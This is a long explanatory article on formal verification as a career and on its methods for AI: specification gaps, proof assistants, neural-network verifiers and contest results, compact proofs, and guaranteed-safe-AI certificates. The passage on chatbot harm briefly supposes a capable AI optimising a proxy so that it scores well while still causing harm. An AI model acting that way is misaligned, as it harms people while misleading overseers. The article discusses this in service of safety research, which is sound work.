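# Formal verification of AI as a high-impact career

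## What formal verification is and which parts of an AI system it can cover

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove or disprove that a computer system meets a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. It is part of the wider field of formal methods, which uses mathematics to specify, model and prove things about computer systems. According to SRI International's slide deck *Formal Methods Program* (2025), engineers now verify microprocessors and cryptographic libraries "almost routinely". Ordinary software has mostly gone unverified because the proofs took too long to write, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries,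 a kind of work that used to take experts years.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines a person's highest-impact career as the one in which they can contribute most to solving one of the world's most pressing problems. "Impact" here means, roughly, raising wellbeing over the long term while counting everyone's interests equally. *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?* defines a job's expected impact as the product of three factors: how pressing the problem is, how effectively the job addresses it, and how well the person fits the work. Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them leaves little impact overall. The organisation's short review of formal verification as a career, *formal verification expert*, carries the label "Sometimes recommended — under-researched".

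### A worked example

Suppose a programmer wants a function that puts a list of whole numbers into ascending order. The implementation is the code that does it. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec*, a University of Michigan paper about bugs in specifications, give the specification that many newcomers write for such a function:

> for every position i before the last: out[i] ≤ out[i+1]

In words, no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no neighbouring pair that could be out of order. So does a program that receives [1, 6, 7, 2] and returns [1, 42, 100]. A verification tool will correctly accept a proof that either program meets the specification, because the programmer's mistake is in the specification itself.

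Adding a second condition, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, fixes this. Goldweber and colleagues express it as an equality of multisets, which are collections where order doesn't matter but repeats do, so a program that turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] fails. It is easy to make the second condition too strict. If the programmer requires the output to equal the input as a sequence, only lists that were already in order can satisfy both conditions. A correct sorting program then fails, and the programmer looks for a bug that the code doesn't have.

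This example shows two gaps. The specification-implementation gap is the difference between the specification and what the system does. If the specification has both conditions but the code drops the last element of every list, the system has this gap, and nobody can prove the code correct until someone fixes it. A finished proof closes the gap. The world-specification gap is the difference between the specification and what people need. The program that returns an empty list meets the first specification but is useless for sorting. No proof about the code can close this gap, because the proof takes the specification as given.

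Even the repaired specification doesn't fully close the world-specification gap. It sets no limit on running time, so a program that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers would satisfy it. And if the items are emails sorted by date, users probably expect messages with the same date to stay in their previous order, which neither condition requires.

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the Software Foundations textbooks, argues that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, because the real requirement is an informal idea in someone's head. A programmer can instead write the specification in two ways and prove that they are equivalent. The chapter does this for "sorted", defining it once as a condition on neighbouring elements and once as a condition on any two positions in the list. A mistake in one version will usually make the equivalence impossible to prove.

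Experienced teams get specifications wrong too. When Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six verified open-source systems, including an Amazon encryption library, they found ten bugs, with at least one in every system. The sample is small, but finding bugs in all six is unlikely to be chance. They also describe how, in January 2022, Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in a verified smart contract (a program that moves money on a blockchain) that was already in use. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof would have passed even with buggy code.

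### How a finite proof covers infinitely many inputs

Testing is the usual alternative to proof. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. A list of ten 32-bit numbers can take about 10^96 different values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that testing makes "exists" claims, such as that some input breaks the program, while formal verification makes "forall" claims, such as that no input does.

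Testing has some advantages over formal verification. It checks the real program as it runs on a real machine, including the compiler and hardware, and a failed test produces a bug report that anyone can reproduce. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification overall, trusts someone who reports finding a bug more than someone who reports verifying a system.

The "forall" claims rest on induction. The method sorts a list by setting the first element aside, sorting the rest, and then inserting that element where it belongs; the sort of an empty list is the empty list. To prove that the output is always in order, the textbook chapter has students go through these steps:

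1. Prove a lemma: inserting a number into an ordered list produces an ordered list.
2. Check the smallest case: the empty list is in order.
3. Assume that the method works on the rest of the list. By the lemma, inserting the first element keeps everything in order, so the method works on the whole list too.

Every finite list is either empty or a single element in front of a shorter list, so the result holds at length zero, then at length one, and so on for every length. A second induction shows that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The proof is short and covers even lists too long for any computer to store.

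How the programmer words the specification affects how hard the proof is, so choosing a convenient wording is a good part of the skill. The chapter gives two equivalent definitions of "sorted", one comparing elements at any two positions and the other comparing only neighbouring elements. Proving insertion sort correct is much harder with the first definition.

Automation also has a hard limit. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs or none have. Most real code is far simpler than the worst case, but a person or a program still has to find the proof, and the available tools divide that work between human and machine in quite different ways.

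### Three families of tools

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic in it. Verification tools built on solvers turn the code and its specification into a formula whose solutions are the inputs for which the code breaks the specification. If the solver finds that no values fit, the property holds for every input. If it finds some, it returns them as a counterexample, which the programmer can run to see the code fail. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the programmer unsure whether the code is wrong or the tool just needs a hint.

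Besides writing the specification, the main human work here is supplying the hints. Dafny is a programming language with a solver-based verifier, and its makers' post *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists the usual kinds of hint. One is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after each pass. This is induction again, over the passes of the loop instead of the elements of the list. Most software developers have never learned the logic that such hints require, which the post identifies as a barrier to wider use.

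Model checking automatically searches the possible behaviours of a system model for a violation of a property. It suits systems in which several things happen at once. For example, two programs might share two files and lock each file before using it. If each program locks one file and then waits for the other, both wait forever. Testers may never hit that timing, but a model checker steps through every order of events. If it finds a violation, it returns a trace of the exact steps that lead to it, which engineers tend to find very useful. Otherwise, it reports that no reachable state violates the property.

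People write the model and the property, and the search then runs automatically. The search can become too large, because ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. When it needs more memory than the computer has, engineers simplify the model or limit the length of the runs they check, and either choice weakens the result. The model is also often separate from the code, so finding no errors in a design doesn't guarantee that programmers implemented it correctly.

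A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program in which people write proofs and a small checker verifies each step. It can handle almost any property that mathematicians can state, and *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, ranks proof assistants as the most powerful and trustworthy tools in the field. A successful attempt produces a complete proof that others can recheck. A failed attempt is much less informative than with the other tools, because it leaves the user with an unproved goal and no counterexample, and an attempt that is nearly finished can look much like a hopeless one. To show that the property is false, the user has to prove its negation.

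Proof assistants have also required the most labour. In CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Coq, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. AI now does much of this work. The Galois post found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, when it was new, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that by September 2026 Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely autonomously, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Proof assistants suit AI unusually well. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

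That leaves people with the parts that the checker can't check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification services, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the new bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the sorting example supports it, since an AI could produce the proof for the empty-list program in seconds.

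### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the proof checker, the specification, the model of the hardware and any other assumptions. For a proof about the source code of a sorting function, it also includes the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions.

Mistakes in the trusted base happen. Goldweber and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. Two were in the specifications, and the other 14 were in the verification tools and the unverified code around the verified parts.

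One way to reduce the amount of trusted code is to verify the compiled program directly, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete compiled program running on Linux, using a method that covers programs from many languages. Keles welcomes this approach but still calls the remaining trusted surface "huge", since it contains models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles also wants people to name the verified properties and the proof's assumptions instead of using the phrase "formally verified software", which is a sensible standard for judging any announcement in this field.

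A side channel is a route for leaks or attacks, such as timing or power use, that the formal model leaves out. Consider a function that compares a typed password with the stored one and stops at the first wrong character. It can meet the specification "accept if and only if the two are equal" and still let an attacker who measures the response time learn how many leading characters were right. SRI's slides also list electromagnetic, acoustic, optical and other channels, along with Row Hammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in the neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover that attack. Engineers who rely on a verified component therefore still need other defences around it.

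### Four targets in an AI system

People apply formal verification to four parts of an AI system:

- The trained network: a neural-network verifier, a tool that proves bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, can show for instance that no small change to an image alters its label.
- A learned controller in its environment: researchers combine a network that steers, say, a drone with a world model, a formal description of the surroundings in which it acts, and prove that the two together never reach an unsafe state.
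- The software and hardware that run AI: engineers verify the operating systems (the seL4 kernel is the best-known case), cryptography and chips that an AI system depends on.
- The code that AI writes: the AI delivers a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof.

The sorting function is much more like the software targets than like a trained network, because two short conditions specify what a sort should do. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good chatbot answer, or even for "this image contains a cat", so people who verify networks have to work with narrower properties that they can write down.

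## Proving bounds on what a neural network can output

A trained neural network is one long formula. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the results, passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer. Anyone who has the weights can write down the formula, so a neural-network verifier can check every input in a region at once. The practitioner specifies a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have, then chooses and runs a verifier, which returns a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Without a proof, the practitioner usually has to refine the question or retrain the network.

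### Stating the region and the property

The most commonly verified property is local robustness. The practitioner takes one input, say a photo that an image classifier labels correctly, and considers the box of all photos made by changing each pixel value by at most ε. The classifier is robust on this box if the correct label gets the highest score for every photo in it. If m(x) is the correct label's score on photo x minus the highest score of any other label, the verifier has to prove that m(x) > 0 for every x in the box. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, researchers often set ε between 1/255 and 8/255, a change that is hard for people to see.

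*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems in the field's annual contest, which include other properties people want to prove. A network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part should be monotone, meaning that moving certain sensor readings in one direction never moves the estimate the wrong way. A network that looks up records in a database should never miss the right place by more than a set distance. A network that plans power flows should keep any violation of the grid's limits within a tolerance.

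The world-specification gap arises at this step. One text benchmark uses a classifier that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers generated variants of each question, used a separate language model to turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the lists. A proof covers every point in the box but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a phrasing nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The regions can also be tiny. In one robotics benchmark, the photos in the region correspond to camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

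### A network small enough to check by hand

ReLU, a very common nonlinear function in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

> h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),  y = h1 + h2

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Nobody can spot such a shortcut in a network with millions of weights, so verifiers need general methods. Suppose the practitioner wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5.

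Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, carries a lowest and highest value through each layer. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y is at most 2. That bound is correct, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 1.5. In fact y can't reach 2, because x1 would have to exceed x2 by 1 while x2 exceeded x1 by 1. The method misses this because the intervals record each neuron's range but not how the neurons' values depend on each other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes", though it adds that the general approach works well in practice.

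Linear relaxation keeps the connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. This gives two upper bounds:

> h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2,  h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

When the verifier adds them, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. This proves the property, and the bound happens to be exact.

To bound ReLU(z) from below, a verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, and it can choose a different slope for each neuron. With slopes α1 and α2, the network satisfies y ≥ (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2), and the right-hand side can be as low as −|α1 − α2|. Equal slopes give the exact answer, y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. Good verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

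The third method is to split the problem into cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, h1 and h2 swap roles, and y is again at most 1. Each case involves only linear algebra, with no ReLU, so the result is exact.

One split was enough here because h1 is positive exactly when h2 is zero. In general, each undecided neuron (one whose ReLU input can be either positive or negative within the region) may need its own split. Each split doubles the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can produce 2^n cases. The contest's ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only 300 neurons each, but that allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

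Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using branch and bound. They compute a linear bound for the whole region, and if that doesn't settle the property, they split on one neuron and compute a new bound for each half. They drop any half whose bound proves the property and keep splitting the rest. This can still be slow in the worst case. One benchmark in the contest encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles as small ReLU networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for those. Even so, four tools solved all 100 puzzles in that benchmark.

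### Choosing a verifier and running it

α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads, won the 2026 contest. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU), which lets it handle many cases in parallel. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the tool improves by gradient ascent, and the β for its way of using the information from splits. In the case x1 ≥ x2 above, y equals x1 − x2, but a lower bound over the whole square is −1 because it ignores the condition that defines the case. That condition makes x1 − x2 non-negative, so subtracting β(x1 − x2) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression. The result, (1 − β)(x1 − x2), is still a valid lower bound, and β = 1 gives the exact answer of 0.

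Marabou builds on SMT solvers. It treats the network as linear equations plus ReLU constraints. It solves the equations first, looks for ReLU constraints that the solution violates, and tries to fix the violations. If repairs keep failing, it splits on a neuron. This can give exact answers for small networks but is hard to scale, and Marabou didn't compete in 2026. Other tools carry shapes such as zonotopes or star sets through the network. These shapes fit the true set of outputs more closely than boxes do.

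Most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. They start at a point in the region and repeatedly move it in the direction that brings the output closest to violating the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic contest entry, only runs this search and then computes a linear bound without any splitting. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (46%), so a newcomer can get quite far with simple methods.

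### What the tools could settle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the July 2026 contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams the year before. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's problems, or 94%. These are its results on some of the tasks:

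| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying questions put to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photos, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
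| Photos in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photos, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a problem is depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems went unsolved. That set also excluded problems that a basic method could already prove, so the solve rate is lower than it would be on a random sample of photos.

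Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" on all 200 transformer problems, but this isn't good evidence that it solved them. The benchmark's makers had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples, so a broken tool that always returned "proved" would get the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Eight of the thirteen tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A "proved" result from a neural-network verifier is therefore weaker evidence than a proof checked by Lean. Trusting the result means trusting the whole verifier, which is a large numerical program. Many verifiers also model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to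 require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. α,β-CROWN, by contrast, builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. Vibecheck borrows from that published work, and Bak had written an earlier verifier, so the project had expert direction. Still, writing verifier code has probably become a much less scarce skill than deciding what to verify and noticing when a tool is wrong.

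### Reading a counterexample: Boeing's collision-avoidance network

Practitioners can learn about a network from a failed proof. In a 2023 study, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the network always turns its own aircraft away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction and are dangerously close, less than 2,750 metres apart. Marabou also found that the network doesn't turn away when an oncoming intruder is exactly at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

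Random testing could easily miss a fault at one exact distance. Engineers normally also measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised, and investigate the rest. But Cofer points out that a few tests can exercise every part of a neural network without revealing unintended behaviour, so full coverage is almost meaningless. Formal analysis gave the Boeing team a specific failure to work on, which led the team to ask, among other things, how to improve the network's training.

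In a related demonstration, the engineers supplemented the analysis with a separate monitor that predicted where both aircraft would go and switched to a conventional backup planner if the network's plan looked unsafe. They also tested this arrangement with a deliberately defective network.

### Retraining the network, or settling for a statistical bound

If a proof times out, the practitioner can shrink the region, allow more time or split the region into smaller boxes. Training a network that is easier to verify often works better. Certified training does this by adjusting the weights to improve the worst score that interval bounds allow across a whole box around each example, whereas ordinary training improves only the score on the example itself. The resulting networks tend to have fewer undecided neurons, so verifiers need fewer splits.

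The textbook describes a theoretical result that any neural network can be closely approximated by another network on which interval bounds are precise, but constructing that network probably takes exponential effort.

In practice, certified training greatly reduces accuracy. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses networks from a leading certified-training method, which combines interval bounds with training on deliberately difficult inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the standard-width network labels 83.5% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it is both correct and robust at ε = 2/255 on 66.0%. At ε = 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training gets well above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with no guarantee. A wider version of the network is slightly more accurate at ε = 2/255 (85.4%), but α,β-CROWN can prove robustness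 on fewer photos (60.3%), partly because 14% of the problems exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Randomised smoothing takes a different approach and ignores the network's internals. Instead of running the classifier once, the practitioner runs it on many copies of the photo with random noise added to every pixel, and takes the most common label. Because the noisy versions of two similar photos overlap heavily, a small change to the photo can only slightly change how often each label wins. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability at least p > 1/2, the winner can't change within a distance of

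> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two photos, treated as lists of pixel values.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so practitioners estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. The guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier needs many runs for each answer. But the method works on networks of any size or design.

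Two tools in the 2026 contest, NNV and n2v, offer another statistical method, conformal prediction. It scales better to large networks than their exact methods, but its guarantee applies to randomly drawn inputs, so it provides little assurance against an attacker who picks the worst input.

### Transformers and language models

Large language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. An attention layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) by its relevance to the current one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of information from all the tokens. This average is difficult to bound because raising one token's weight lowers all the others.

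Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of this problem exactly: finding the lowest possible softmax-weighted average of some fixed values, given an interval for each token's score. If all scores but one stay fixed, the average moves in only one direction as the remaining score rises, so the worst case has each score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. But the worst case should give as much weight as possible to tokens with low values and as little as possible to those with high values. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by value and only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones. With 49 tokens, it checks 50 candidates instead of about 560 trillion.

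On small attention networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 tokens and ε = 0.03, this raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits and a smaller ε of 0.02, the share rose only from 3% to 13%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from separate intervals alone. The hand-worked network has the same limit, since a verifier given only that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1 cannot prove a bound on their sum lower than 2. Tighter bounds require tracking how the scores depend on each other.

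Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) track some of those dependencies in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they applied their method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They took 50 text samples and let the numbers that represent each token vary by up to 0.002. For 45 samples, they certified that the model's predicted next token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. For 20 samples, or 40%, they certified that it stays ahead of every other token in the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

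This is an advance in scale, but the guarantee is narrow. A change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a text contains no other text. Rewording a prompt moves it far outside that region. The certificates are also not strict proofs, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. An attack search over 450 combinations of sample and region size, including some on a smaller model, found no counterexample, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists. Checking a property of just the second layer of a GPT-2 version with 355 million parameters took about 45 minutes per sample.

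### Compact proofs and the dispute over verifying large models

Bound propagation treats a network as a formula and doesn't use any understanding of why it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether proofs could require less computation if they drew on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of K numbers, then tried to prove a lower bound on how often the models answer correctly.

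The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that is about 17 million sequences, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64. Researchers who know how the model works can write a proof that needs less computation. A model that solves this task attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. Researchers can check those two steps separately, without running every sequence, and assume the worst about whatever their explanation leaves out. The computation then drops from exponential in K, the number of positions, to roughly the cube of the model's dimensions, or slightly less with a more detailed understanding.

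*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights and a human explanation of the model, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee with less computation. So even if nobody needs the guarantee itself, researchers can use the method to grade explanations, which is otherwise hard to do objectively.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Every explanation leaves out small residual effects with no pattern that a proof could use. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction, so the bound gets looser with each step. The same weakness produced the bound of 2 in the worked network. The team suggests replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would no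 longer be formal verification.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, reads the paper as close to a negative result. Dougherty's main reason is that if proofs take barely less than cubic compute for a toy task on a toy model, they will take far too much for a leading language model. The proofs were also numerical computations that no proof assistant checked. Dougherty has given up on applying formal methods to the learned network itself and prefers other uses of them.

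The cubic growth in computation wouldn't rule out large models by itself. The cube of 100,000, a typical vocabulary size for a language model, is 10^15, and a modern GPU can do that many operations in under a minute. The stronger reason for pessimism is that the cubic figure comes from a one-layer model doing a task that people fully understand. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a large language model, and with dozens of layers the leftover errors would have many more chances to build up.

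*Evaluating Explanations* cites follow-up work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Zhang and colleagues criticise the original paper for relying on handcrafted explanations of one small model, and use a method that needs no such explanation. They applied it to two attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated names. Under changes of up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its main focus in all 60 test sentences and the other in only 1.7% of cases. Inspecting single inputs had missed this difference.

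These results suggest that formal methods can help researchers check claims about what happens inside a model. They give little reason to expect a proof that a leading model is safe, so Dougherty's conclusion on that point still looks right.

### Who uses these skills, and where the method stops

Aviation has the clearest demand for formal verification. Regulators expect developers to show that safety-critical software has no unintended behaviour, and testing can't show this for a network. In 2023, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, completed a project with the European aviation regulator that proposed using formal methods to meet some certification objectives. Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most safety-critical functions, where a failure could be catastrophic. Cofer lists α,β-CROWN, NNV and Marabou among the suitable tools.

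Most of the tools come from universities, though PyRAT comes from CEA, a French public research body. Industrial use appears to be limited so far. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found little real-world validation and persistent trouble scaling to large models. The number of studies per year stayed roughly steady while AI grew enormously.

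Cofer says networks that interpret camera images are much harder to certify because they are large and nobody can write complete requirements for them. Even when the inputs are simple numbers, a proof about the network covers one decision at a time. Such a proof alone can't show that a series of turns keeps two aircraft apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move between decisions, which the network's formula doesn't describe.

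## Proving that a learned controller stays safe in its environment

Engineers need a world model to prove claims about outcomes, such as "the two aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other", and not just about the network's outputs. In this example, the model must cover how fast each aircraft flies, how tightly it can turn and how hard the wind can push it.

Control engineers routinely work this way with simple controllers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the approach to the most capable AI systems.

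### What the framework requires

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- The world model predicts what each of the AI's outputs would cause. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where it is inexact it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public decides how much risk to accept.
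- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Outsiders should be able to audit the result.

Proving that a learned controller stays safe doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works internally. Compact proofs failed because they needed that explanation. But people have to trust the world model, which becomes part of the trusted base.

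Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 0 is having none, level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Strong guarantees need at least level 8. A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is rigorous only about the simulator, which may behave quite differently from the world.

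The framework treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. If the modellers know how often gusts occur, they put that probability in the model. If they have no good probability for something, such as what a pedestrian will do next, they list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to prove safety for every one.

The work has five steps: model the dynamics, set a bound on the probability of harm, train a certificate, check it, and monitor the system once it is running. For the second step, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example specification that sets an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This comparison with doing nothing means that the AI doesn't have to prevent every accident.

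Defining harm for a whole system is often easier than specifying what a component, such as an image classifier, should do. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is fairly easy to define in a model that contains cars and pedestrians. Harm from a chatbot is much harder to define, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could use a simpler proxy, but a capable system that optimises for it may find ways to score well while still causing harm.

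### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a drone flies over open ground next to a wall. Its controller is a small neural network that takes the distance to the wall as input and outputs a direction. A neural-network verifier has proved that the output is "away from the wall" at every distance. Each second, the drone moves one metre away from the wall, unless a gust pushes it one metre closer. In the world model, the chance of a gust is 9% per second. The drone starts two metres from the wall and crashes if that distance reaches zero. What is the chance that it ever crashes?

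Simulation can't fully answer this, because "ever" has no time limit. A certificate can. Let d be the distance in metres, and take the function

> V(d) = 10^(−d)

so V is 1 at the wall, 0.1 at one metre and 0.01 at two metres. It has three properties:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The only unsafe state is the wall, where V = 1.
3. V never rises in expectation. A gust multiplies V by 10 and a normal move divides it by 10, so the expected value after one second is 0.09 × 10V + 0.91 × 0.1V = 0.991V, slightly less than V.

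Together with the starting value of 0.01, these properties imply that the chance of ever crashing is at most 1%. Let q be the probability that the drone has crashed by some given time, and suppose that a crashed drone stays at the wall. The average value of V at that time is then at least q, because V is 1 if the drone has crashed and never negative otherwise. But the average started at 0.01 and can't have risen, so q is at most 0.01, however late the given time is.

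The proof again uses induction, this time over seconds, so checking a single step is enough to cover an endless flight. The certificate's bound is close to the true value, which in this simple case can be calculated exactly as (0.09/0.91)², or about 0.98%.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected value never rises, so V is called a supermartingale certificate. Systems without randomness have a simpler counterpart, the barrier certificate, a function that is low in every starting state and high in every unsafe state. No step can take the function from low to high.

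Finding V took some insight, but checking it took one line of arithmetic. This difference makes certificates attractive for AI safety, because a powerful but untrusted AI can search for a certificate and a small, trusted program can check it.

### When the world model is wrong

If gusts actually occur 10% of the time instead of 9%, the expected value of V after a second becomes 1.09V, so the third property fails, and the true chance of a crash is about 1.2%. If gusts occur 20% of the time, the chance of a crash is 6.25%, and at 50% the drone is certain to hit the wall eventually. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it describes a drone in calmer weather. The model also leaves out any gust strong enough to push the drone two metres at once.

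Engineers can protect against some errors by building in a margin. With V(d) = 4^(−d), the expected value of V never rises for any gust probability up to 20%, even if the probability changes from second to second. A drone that starts four metres from the wall then has at most a 1 in 256 chance (0.39%) of ever crashing. The modellers need only an upper limit on the gust probability, not its exact value. The drawback is that the drone has to start further from the wall.

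Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest discounting a guarantee for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)^n

over n steps. For one hour of decisions at one per second, n is 3,600. If ε is one in a million, the result is 99.6%. If ε is one in a thousand, it is under 3%, which is practically worthless. Long guarantees therefore need extremely reliable models, and someone has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

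### Training a certificate for an aircraft

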